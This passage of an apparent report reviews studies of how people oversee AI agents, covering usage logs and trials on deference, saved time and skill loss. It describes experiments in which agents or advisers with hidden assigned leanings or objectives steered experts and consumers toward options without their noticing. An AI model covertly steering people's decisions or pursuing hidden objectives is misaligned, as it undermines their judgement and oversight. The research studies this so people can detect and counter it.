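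Many developers have stopped checking code before agents commit it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor*, the share of Cursor's developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a single month. A colleague may still read the code at the pull request, but that colleague did not ask for the code and knows less about what it was meant to do.

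### Claude Code: crediting each decision to someone

Of the four vendors, only Anthropic has tried to count decisions. Its study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, classified each as planning or execution, and credited it to Claude or to the user. The 70% and 20% figures are the user's shares of planning and execution decisions, calculated for each session and then averaged.

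In the March reconciliation, a classifier working this way might list five planning decisions by the accountant: how to match lines, what to do with payments in transit, booking the fees, the $100 cut-off, and the test for being finished. It might also list one by the agent, to treat the second $1,000 payment as a duplicate. The accountant's share would be five out of six, or 83%. If the agent never said it was making a choice, the classifier might miss that decision, and her share would be 100%. Either way, the decision that made the accounts wrong would count for no more than the one about bank fees.

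The result also depends on what counts as a user's decision. Suppose Claude proposes three ways to handle foreign currency and recommends one, and the user types "yes, do that". The user made the choice, but Claude supplied the options and the recommendation, and the classifier has only two labels. If such decisions are labelled as the user's, some of the 70% consists of approvals. If three in every seven of the users' planning decisions were approvals like this, the share that began with the user would be 40%, and Anthropic's conclusion that people decide what to build would need many qualifications.

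The classifier can also make the opposite error and credit Claude with choices made before the session. A user who has settled the approach in a meeting, or written it into a project file that Claude loads at the start, may type only one line during the session.

Anthropic checked some of its classifiers against data that the software records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions classified as creating or modifying code contained changed lines. But a log of changed lines doesn't show who chose the approach, and Anthropic acknowledges that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard to check the classifiers against.

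#### When Claude does the planning

Claude took about 16 actions per instruction in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. The people who make the fewest decisions therefore step in least often and have more to review each time.

Long runs can come from people who specify the job precisely as well as from people who hand over the whole problem. An expert's instruction typically set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, while a novice's set off about five actions and 600 words. The length of a run is therefore a poor guide to who is in charge.

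Sessions mainly about planning or understanding existing code made up 14% of the total. The kinds of work that grew over the seven months were operating software, from 14% to 21% of sessions, and writing and data analysis, from about 10% to 20%. Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. People were handing over more kinds of execution and needed less help with repairs. If their work were also moving towards deciding, one might expect more planning sessions, but people may have planned more away from the keyboard, which these figures would not capture.

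#### Expertise and occupation

Expertise gives a larger relative advantage in sessions that run into trouble, such as an error or a failed test. Novices reached verified success in 4% of these sessions, and experts in 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of them without any code written, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and broad type of user, so the gap doesn't simply reflect experts choosing other tasks.

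Some of the link between expertise and success probably reflects how the two are measured. The classifier tends to rate people who tell Claude to run the tests as more expert, and those people are also more likely to get the hard evidence that a verified success requires. The figures for abandoned sessions are less affected by this because they depend partly on whether Claude wrote any code, which the software records.

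If users supply the judgement and the agent writes the code, a programming background should matter less than it used to. Among sessions that changed code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. All ten of the largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software workers. Managers did slightly better than software workers, perhaps because directing an agent is like directing people, or perhaps because managers are more likely to tell the agent that its work succeeded, which counts as evidence of success.

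These averages aren't adjusted for differences in the tasks people chose. Success means that users got what they set out to get, and a lawyer's script for finding missing clauses in contracts is probably easier to write than most of what a software engineer attempts. The small gap suggests that people can now get working code without being able to write it, but not that a lawyer could do an engineer's job.

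Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity. In these runs, a person may make a few decisions during setup but makes none while the agent works. The 70% covers only interactive use, so it could stay the same even as people's share of all decisions fell.

### SWE-chat: how often people object

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how often people object while working with an agent, which gives a rough indication of how often they catch the choices it makes on its own. The data covers almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 requests, from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of it comes from Claude Code. Because the logs are public, other researchers can check the work, which they can't do with the vendors' studies.

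In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of requests. They also interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. An interruption or an objection followed half of all requests. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. The developers clearly checked at least some of the work, but they usually had to find the problem themselves, as the accountant did.

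Many of the corrections concerned how the agent should do the work as well as what it should do. The most common type of user, which Baumann and colleagues call the "expert nitpicker", keeps a steady goal and meticulously corrects the output. This suggests that Anthropic's division, in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how, is somewhat too neat. The agent may make 80% of the execution decisions at first, but users may then overrule a fair number of them.

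Only 59% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit, and developers chose to discard most of the rest. Deciding what to keep required quite a lot of judgement.

However, people can object only to problems they notice. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, a style known as vibe coding. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the latest months of the study. Vibe coders objected about as often as other users but kept more of the agent's code, 65% compared with 56% in sessions where person and agent both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues point out that vibe coders may have kept more because the code was better or because they checked it less closely.

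Results from an automatic security scanner give some reason to suspect that vibe-coded commits get less scrutiny. These commits introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote everything. The comparison isn't conclusive, because vibe coders may also build the kinds of program that such a scanner flags more often. But the developer either missed or accepted each weakness the scanner found in a commit.

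Open-source developers who volunteer their logs are early adopters, and many of them presumably care about their project. An employee with many tickets to close might object less to what an agent does. The size of any difference is unknown because companies don't publish their employees' sessions.

### Codex: longer requests and several agents at once

People can only catch the agent's decisions if they have time to look, and OpenAI's records give an idea of how far users spread their attention. Johnston and colleagues compared people with personal accounts, people with business accounts, and OpenAI's own staff. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, but the three populations use it very differently:

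| In the weeks before 11 June 2026 | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active ChatGPT or Codex users who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of the text that ChatGPT and Codex produced | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a saved set of instructions, or "skill" | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

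The top two rows differ because heavy users produce far more text than everyone else. Over four-fifths of business users had not used Codex in the previous 28 days, so a headline figure such as 63% does not mean that most office workers now delegate to agents.

People who use it are asking for longer tasks than before. Johnston and colleagues took a 0.1% sample of personal accounts whose owners allowed OpenAI to train on their data, and had an AI model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of these users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share with at least one request estimated at more than an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

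Because the measure is "at least one", it would rise even if people sent more requests of the same kind. If one request in a thousand is worth eight hours, a user who sends 21 a month has a 2.1% chance of sending one, and a user who sends 295 has a 25.6% chance. Volume would therefore have to grow fourteenfold to explain the change on its own. That seems unlikely, since messages per Cursor user grew by 44% in eight months, so the requests probably did get larger. However, the estimates cover the work people asked for, which the agent may not have delivered.

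Larger requests leave more choices unstated, and users tend to make their largest request first in a conversation. The opening request is more than twice as likely as the fourth to be worth over an hour of work. Users hand over a broad piece of work, see what comes back and then refine it, so the agent settles much of the approach before the user has seen anything.

People who run several agents at once have less attention for each. During the week of the study, nearly 29% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more running at some point. The heaviest 1% of staff ran up about 71 hours of agent work in a day by running agents in parallel. Someone who spent a full eight-hour day only checking that work would have less than seven minutes for each hour of it. Cursor similarly found that 86.6% of its most engaged group of customers started a conversation while another agent was running, compared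 with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth.

Typical use is much lighter. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June, which leaves plenty of time to read what they produce. OpenAI is also about as favourable a setting for using agents as exists, because employees have unlimited use, training sessions and colleagues who build the product. Johnston and colleagues caution that it does not represent the typical organisation.

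Skills can let people reuse judgement that someone else supplied. A skill is a reusable set of instructions, such as a team's writing standards or the steps for a recurring report. Between 1 March and 11 June 2026, the share of weekly Codex users who invoked one rose from 5.4% to 26.6%. The accountant could put her matching rules and her $100 cut-off in a skill, and colleagues could run it every month without deciding anything. In the earlier arithmetic, this kind of reuse reduced employment. It also makes decisions harder to count, because the colleague who runs the skill types only one line and the rules come from someone else.

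Johnston and colleagues expect judgement, oversight, coordination and review to matter more as people delegate more. Their figures for tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), hours and numbers of agents are consistent with that, but don't measure how well anyone supervised. Executives and managers used Codex more for documents, but people at every level delegated a broad mix of work, and the study did not find a clear split in which junior staff use it to write code and senior staff use it to manage.

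### Perplexity: the same request to a search tool and an agent

People give agents different work from what they give chat assistants, which makes the two hard to compare. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares 10,000 pairs of nearly identical opening requests that the same users typed into two Perplexity products. One is a search tool, which answers questions, and the other is Computer, an agent available since February 2026, which carries out tasks. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, while the search tool took 33 seconds.

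They then took 1,000 pairs in which both conversations continued and had an AI model classify all 15,507 follow-up requests. The paper's summary describes a shift "toward higher-order work such as verification and extension". The main categories were:

| Kind of follow-up request | Search | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the existing answer | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| New subtask | 17.0% | 16.5% |
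| Extension of the result | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Revision | 13.9% | 14.1% |
| Verification | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Short directive, such as "go on" or "try again" | 11.6% | 9.9% |

The shift is real for extensions but very small for verification. With this many requests, the usual margin of error on a gap between two such percentages is about one point either way, so chance alone could account for the 0.8-point difference in verification. Computer users sent more follow-ups per conversation, about 8.4 compared with 7.1, so they also made more verification requests, roughly 0.88 per conversation compared with 0.69. The mix of things people typed was still nearly the same with an agent as with a search tool.

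A verification request is also a message to the AI, such as asking Computer to check a total, and Computer then does the checking. A user who opens the spreadsheet and adds up the column herself leaves no message, so the category may miss the kind of verification that matters most to the strong claim.

The pairs aren't a true experiment either, because people may type the same request twice to compare the products or because the first answer disappointed them. If disappointed searchers tended to move on to Computer, the search tool would look worse than it is. This might partly explain why users showed clear dissatisfaction with 2.9% of the search tool's responses, compared with 1.3% of Computer's.

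#### Minutes that nobody measured

Yang and colleagues estimate that Computer cut the time for a task from 269 minutes to 36. The 269 minutes is their estimate for a person using the search tool, assuming, for example, 15 minutes to write a file and 5 to run a command. A separate estimate by an AI model was 227 minutes. The 36 minutes is made up of 26 for Computer and 10 for a person to write the request and review the result.

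The ten minutes of oversight are also an assumption. Agents would still save time if the figure were much larger, since oversight would have to take about 24 times as long to cancel the advantage. But the argument about judgement depends on the length and quality of the review, and the estimate uses the same ten minutes for every task, from travel plans to legal work. According to the discussion, users reallocate their time toward direction, verification and extension, though the logs record messages and nobody measured how users spent their time.

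Computer stopped to consult people more often than the search tool did. It paused in 38% of sessions, for approval in 24.2% and to ask an open question in 16.9%. Users stopped it in 3.7% of sessions, only slightly more than the 3.4% for the search tool, even though it ran 48 times as long. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that users trust it to finish, but users may also have gone to do something else. Computer's frequent pauses and Claude Code's rare ones suggest that the number of decisions people make depends partly on how often the vendor designed the agent to ask.

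#### Higher-order work, done by the agent

To see how demanding the requests were, Yang and colleagues classified one Computer request and one search request from each of 5,000 users. Under the categories of Autor, Levy and Murnane, 71% of Computer requests were abstract, non-routine work, compared with 53% of search requests. Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from education research, rises from remembering, understanding and applying to analysing, evaluating and creating. On that scale, 76% of Computer requests needed one of the top three levels, compared with 55% of search requests.

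These percentages describe what people handed to the agent, so they don't show that people moved up to more demanding work. Autor and colleagues predicted that machines would take routine work and leave non-routine work to people, but here seven in ten requests to the agent were non-routine. If anything, this is evidence against the strong claim. A defender could correctly answer that the person still chose to attempt the harder task and decided what it was for, but the classification of requests doesn't establish this.

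The label also covers a good deal of execution. Half of Computer requests were at the "create" level, compared with 26% of search requests, and that level includes producing code, reports and designs, much of which is execution as defined here. Without it, analysing and evaluating together account for 26% of Computer requests and 29% of search requests. The whole gap therefore comes from people asking the agent to make things more often, and it is weak evidence about how much judgement they exercise with either tool.

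Users attempted more work outside their own field with Computer than with search. Among 8,000 people whose occupation Yang and colleagues inferred from their searches, 59% of Computer requests fell outside it, compared with 50% of searches. The gap was 19 points for managers and one point for people in finance. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents help with tasks that are hard to produce but relatively easy to verify. This may be true of a chart or a website. It is less likely to be true of a contract requested by a marketing manager, who would have gone to a lawyer partly because they couldn't tell a good contract from a bad one. According to the theory of delegation and expertise, checking by users like this is the least useful.

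### What happens outside the log

The strong and weak claims are both about how work changes, so testing either one requires a baseline. Cursor's records include one for merged code, and Perplexity's include a comparison between two products. There is no baseline for decisions, because nobody classified the planning decisions of developers in 2022, when junior programmers often worked from specifications that somebody else had written. If those programmers made 30% of the planning decisions then, the 70% that people make in Claude Code sessions would be a large increase. If programmers made nearly all of them, 70% would be a decrease.

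The logs also cover only what people do inside the product. If an agent saves the accountant three hours on the reconciliation, the logs record the reconciliation but not how she uses the time saved. She might investigate the supplier's invoices, answer email or start five more agents, and only the last of these would appear in the data. The weak claim is that people spend more of their working day directing and checking, so testing it requires asking workers or their employers about the rest of the day, as Anthropic has done with its own staff.

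Even a longer log would not show whether people read entries before approving them, because the click that accepts a good entry is the same either way. The difference appears only when an entry is wrong. Researchers therefore need cases in which they know the right answer and can vary whether people have AI help, as in a randomised trial on analysts' decisions.

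## Experiments: saved time, deference to agents and loss of skill

In a randomised trial, researchers assign an AI tool to people at random. The groups with and without it should otherwise be alike, so any large difference between them probably comes from the tool. Researchers have used such trials to study where saved time goes, who makes the decisions when an expert works with an agent, and how well people understand work that AI has done for them. Most of the trials are small or short, and some test chat assistants rather than agents.

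### Where the saved time goes

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft worked with 66 large firms, which recruited 7,137 workers. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, a chat-type assistant built into the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. The firms kept to this assignment for six months. Workers who used Copilot spent about two fewer hours a week on email. Dillon and colleagues detected no change in their mix of tasks, so the saved time did not visibly go to higher-order work such as planning or directing.

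A companion study, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), covered over 6,000 workers at 56 firms. Workers with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as colleagues without it, and somewhat faster, so the time they saved didn't come from answering fewer people. Meeting time fell significantly at some firms and rose significantly at just as many.

Two hours is about 5% of a 40-hour week. If a worker spread them evenly over ten other activities, each would grow by 12 minutes a week, which would be hard to detect amid the normal variation in office work. One worker also can do little to change her own job, because her manager sets her duties and her colleagues fill her calendar, and giving an assistant to her alone affects neither.

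Copilot users also had to take the next step themselves. In the earlier worked example, judgement took a larger share of the day only because agents had cut execution time by nine-tenths, and faster email is a much smaller change. The Copilot trials are therefore fair evidence against the weak claim for chat assistants, but they provide little evidence about agents.

*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a trial in which Anthropic gave 400 quantitative social scientists two months of Claude Code, starting in March 2026. None of them had adopted coding agents before. Anthropic surveyed them and a control group over six months. *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the team recruited 1,208 researchers in the United States and Canada, 248 of whom already used such agents, which would leave about 560 people in the control group.

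The researchers with Claude Code started 14% more empirical projects, but they did not submit or post significantly more papers, and their work scored no better on quality. Agrawal and colleagues' model of cognitive tools predicts the increase in projects, because more ideas are worth trying when execution takes less effort. The ideas that researchers pursue only for that reason are probably worse, on average, than the ones they would have pursued anyway. The six-month trial may have been too short to show an increase in papers, since a social science paper often takes years.

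The treatment was also mild. Researchers with free access were more likely than the control group to use AI for data cleaning (34% against 25%), analysis (42% against 35%) and robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under other assumptions (39% against 28%). So the trial led only about one person in ten to take up AI for a given task. If only those people had started extra projects, each would have had to start more than twice as many as before to raise the whole group's average by 14%. More likely, some researchers who already used a chat assistant for these tasks switched to Claude Code, which these percentages don't measure.

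The trial may be most useful for showing how comparisons between users and non-users of agents can mislead. Researchers who had chosen to adopt agents before the trial began produced more research than those who hadn't, and an AI grader scored their work higher. Researchers randomly assigned an agent showed neither advantage. Early adopters had also had longer to learn, but much of their lead probably reflects differences that existed before they adopted agents. Studies of usage records often compare keen users with everyone else, so they are likely to overstate the effect of agents too.

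Counts of projects and papers don't show how people spent their hours. Testing the weak claim for agents would require a trial long enough for jobs to change. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a Harvard Business School trial inside a large company, was due to run for ten days in February 2026, according to its registration. That may be long enough to measure speed and quality.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

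The strong claim holds only if people make the decisions that agents leave to them. By Anthropic's count, users make about 70% of the planning decisions in a Claude Code session, but some of those may be approvals of what Claude proposed. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) introduces a trial that can distinguish people's own decisions from approvals, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026). Every participant had an agent, and the researchers randomised the agent's opinion. If experts decide for themselves, the randomly assigned opinion should make no difference to what they choose.

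The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, each played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative, Greenfields. Greenfields subsidises a voluntary advisory service for farms, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board's threshold was a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. The analysts used farm records to produce an estimate, an uncertainty range and a recommendation.

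They did this with Claude Code in about an hour. On the way they faced four analytical decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, shows along with the final recommendation:

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms at one level | Compare how farms changed over time |
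| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Only the farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | Roll out the service | Discontinue it |

Neither option in the first four rows is an error, but two analysts who choose differently could give the board opposite recommendations even if all their calculations are correct. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the advice raises yields by 6% and costs by 4%. Yield per hectare then rises by 6%, well over the board's threshold, but yield per unit of cost rises by only about 2%, which is below it.

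For each participant and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report from a German site about AI, a hidden instruction gave the agent its side and told it to argue honestly, not alter the data and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know that the agent's view was assigned, and none of them guessed.

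On the four analytical decisions, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival (86% minus 14%). On one simple reading, the coin flip determined 72 of every 100 decisions, and the analysts decided the other 28 independently, agreeing with the agent on half of those by chance.

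On 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and the researchers suspect that many analysts had no opinion yet. On 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent argued for one option and seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. In anchoring, people's later judgements shift towards the first figure or proposal they see.

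Forming an opinion first only somewhat protected analysts from the agent's influence. When the agent argued against an analyst's initial view, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed. IT之家 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce this influence. However, a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference between experienced and new analysts.

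#### The recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its lean shifted the choice between rolling out and discontinuing by 17 percentage points, a difference of roughly four people with about 25 assigned to each lean. If the lean had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large (the p-value) would be 0.069, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

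Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the lean led analysts to make recommendations that clashed with their own estimates, for example by finding a 6% gain but advising the board to end the service. The effect was 23 points with a p-value of 0.110, so chance could again explain it. This was the only outcome in the trial that came close to measuring bad decisions.

The analysts may not have kept control of the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The gap amounts to about ten people, and an exploratory prediction from so few people may look better than it is. But the farm example suggests why the effect could be real. The choice of measure does much to determine the advice, and an analyst might weigh the last step carefully after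 letting the agent settle the earlier ones.

#### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants who had sided with the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

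Someone who hears a good argument and accepts it can honestly give it as her reason, and she need not say where she heard it. The researchers leave open whether their participants were persuaded or simply went along. Either way, asking people how much they relied on AI is a poor way to find out, which matters for any survey in which workers report that they still make the decisions.

People also misjudge what influences their decisions when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price swayed their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, while most of the estate agents denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgement.

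### When following the agent is reasonable

Deference is not always a mistake. Studies of over-reliance usually look at cases where people follow an AI that is wrong or overrule one that is right. Herdagdelen and colleagues chose decisions with no right answer, so none of their analysts made an error by following the agent. The analysts had an hour, were new to farming and worked for a fictional cooperative, so they may have had little reason to argue over how to weight the farms. Busy people often accept a competent colleague's suggestion on such points.

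The agent was also useful. In Herdagdelen and colleagues' comparison group, which worked without AI, 55% of analyses contained serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% with the agent. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. People were not randomly assigned to the comparison group, so part of the difference may come from who was in it, but the difference is large. If more than half of unaided analyses are seriously flawed, a board would do better with sound work that leans one way than with independent judgement based on a coding error.

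That reply is strong, but it treats finding errors and choosing measures as a single service. An agent could find the coding error without choosing the measure of productivity, or it could set out both measures and leave the choice open. Nothing in the trial suggests that analysts had to accept the agent's preferences to get its accuracy.

Following an agent also makes most sense where someone can check its record. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes Microsoft's trial of its own agent for sorting emails that staff have reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick people into handing over passwords or money). Analysts with the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute of work, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate than the control group's. A security team can learn how far to trust such an agent because each email either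 is or isn't an attack, but there is no such check on whether yield per hectare was the right measure for Greenfields.

Good average results can also hide losses among the most skilled people. The Transmitter mentions a study of 50 professional mammogram readers who worked with and without computer-aided detection, a forerunner of today's medical AI. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at spotting difficult cancers with it. Six readers is a very small sample, and newer systems may well be better, but skilled people have the most to lose when they move towards an adviser's opinion.

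#### When the adviser is biased

The analysts could not have known that a coin flip had decided which side the agent favoured. In ordinary use an agent's preference may have a sensible basis, and then trusting it is reasonable. The trial's more worrying result is that nobody noticed when the preference carried no information. The analysts would presumably have followed it just as readily if it had come from a flaw in training or a company's commercial interest.

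Another experiment found that people can follow bad advice and still call it helpful. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the work of Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, who had 233 people consult AI advisers about everyday matters, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work. Each decision had four options, one of them designed to be the best. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. They raised people's preference for the inferior options by up to 38 points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones, yet between 76% and 87% of their users called them helpful. The advisers only gave advice, and these weren't professional decisions, so the result may not carry over to experts working with agents.

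In the analysts' trial, the researchers told the agent to take a side. An agent without that instruction might push less, but it would still favour some options. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. When Anthropic announced its trial with social scientists, it wrote that AI's "distinctive analytical choices could stamp our collective understanding" of the economy and society.

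A rough calculation shows how this could mislead a manager who wants a second opinion. If opinions on a question divide evenly, two analysts working alone will agree half the time. If both use agents that favour the same answer, and each follows the agent 86% of the time, they will agree 76% of the time. The chance that they agree on four such questions in a row would be about one in three, compared with one in sixteen if they worked alone. The manager would think two experts had reached the same view independently, when most of their agreement came from one model.

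#### How far the trial can be trusted

The small sample can't explain an effect as large as 72 points, but it might explain the smaller effects. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the 50 participants had started. Registering late gives less protection against choosing an analysis after seeing its results, and that protection matters most for borderline results such as the one on the recommendation.

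The setting probably did more to raise the figure. Participants knew the statistics but not the subject, nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis, and the result would not affect any real farm. A consultant who had worked with one cooperative for a decade would already have views on how to measure its productivity, and would presumably defend them better. The accountant in the earlier example caught the wrong $1,000 entry because she knew the supplier. But companies often use agents so that people can take on work outside their own field, and the analysts in this trial may be quite typical of those people.

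In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to ordinary work. They had 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science take a hiring assessment that a major American company uses, all with the same agent, and think aloud as they worked. Participants who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less. The study was small and had no random assignment, so it can't establish that expertise caused the caution. Its results do fit with the trial of 50 analysts if experts are better at spotting errors than at noticing a choice between two correct options, because an ordinary review looks for errors and the farm analysis contained none.

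#### Asking for the person's view first

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could point out decisions as they arise, give the best argument for each option, or ask what the person thinks before offering a view. Turner suggests adding an instruction to the file that an agent reads at the start of a project, telling it to flag such choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The researchers have not tested any of these remedies.

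Their switching results allow a rough guess at how much it would help to ask analysts for their view first. Suppose every analyst states a view and the agent then disagrees with half of them. About 93% keep their view when it agrees and 60% switch when it disagrees, so about 77% of decisions would still match the agent's lean, down from 86%. The true figure could be higher, because people who volunteer an opinion are probably surer of it than people who are asked for one. If so, asking first would do little unless the agent also stopped arguing for its own side. Giving the best case for both options seems more promising, since the analysts mostly heard the case for only one.

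### Learning with AI

Noticing a doubtful choice takes skill, and the trials on learning test whether people build that skill when AI does the execution. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year, and none knew Trio, a Python package of ready-made code for programs that handle several jobs at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant in a sidebar that could read their code and would write the correct solution on request. Because it was a chat assistant, they still had to put the code in place themselves. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, that they had known was coming.

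The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average developer with AI did worse than about 77% of those without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference is small enough to be chance. The quiz gap was widest on debugging (working out why code fails), the skill a person needs to check an agent's work.

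Anthropic suspects that the errors did the teaching. Developers without AI ran into more of them, including mistakes about the very ideas the quiz covered, and had to resolve them alone. The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How developers used the AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
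| Began with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 33%, and the twelve in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as the developers without AI, in about the same time. This suggests that people can use AI without learning less, provided they use it to understand the work. The evidence is thin, though. The developers chose how to use the AI, and the curious ones might have scored well in any case. Comparing the better half of one group with the whole of the other also makes the better half look stronger. The 86% comes from two people, who worked almost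 exactly like the developers who delegated everything, except that they then asked follow-up questions.

#### Understanding code that an agent wrote

A trial with a true agent gave a similar result. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a variant of noughts and crosses, without knowing that there would be a test. One group had an agent that edited their files directly and let them accept or reject each change. The other had a chatbot that could not see their code and would offer only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt everything themselves.

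Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. But they then did much worse than the chatbot group on twelve questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained or what would happen if a certain line changed. The gap was over 0.8 standard deviations (p < 0.002). AI wrote the questions to fit each student's code and marked the websites, but the researchers checked both against human work and found no major problems.

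Last, every student had 20 minutes to add features to their own website, such as a reset button, using only the chatbot. The former agent users started with better code but did at most slightly better. Once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the agent users did worse, which suggests that their poor understanding of the code roughly offset its higher quality.

Students who knew more about web development built better websites with the chatbot, but with the agent everyone did well regardless of background. The stronger students who used the agent still understood their code better. A manager who judged the agent users by their finished websites would not know who could check the next one. A classroom or hiring test that allows agents has the same problem.

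Reviewing the agent's changes helped a little:

| How students reviewed the agent's edits | Students | Score on understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Let changes through by typing the next request | 6 | 62% |
| Accepted all changes at once | 20 | 66% |
| Rejected changes or edited them by hand | 15 | 66% |
| Accepted changes file by file | 7 | 78% |

Some students used more than one method. The careful reviewers knew more to begin with, yet they still scored below the chatbot group's average. This is a problem for the strong claim, which assumes that reviewing keeps people competent. It suggests that reading someone else's solution, even attentively, teaches less than having to find one.

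#### What these trials say about skill

Both trials tested learners within a session of an hour or two. They show people failing to gain a skill or to understand a piece of work. Neither followed experienced workers to see whether they lose skills they already have, as Bainbridge warned could happen to plant operators. The results therefore apply more to juniors who have never done the work by hand than to people with years of practice.

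One of the students wondered why anyone should learn this when AI can do the building, which is a fair question about a web game. The students had to do the final task without the agent, and with it they could presumably have added a reset button in a minute. If agents are always available and nearly always right, understanding one's own code matters less than these tests imply. But the strong claim is that people remain useful because they can tell when the agent is wrong, and that requires somebody to understand the work.

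Balepur and colleagues propose that agents should discourage people from pasting in a task without reading it, write simpler code and prompt users to engage with that code. Like the remedies for deference, these proposals have not been tested. The closest thing to a remedy that either learning trial compared with an agent was a chatbot. People who used it had to write the code themselves and understood it, but they took longer and finished less of the job. Students who used the agent recognised that they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent.

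## Tests of how well AI makes judgement calls itself

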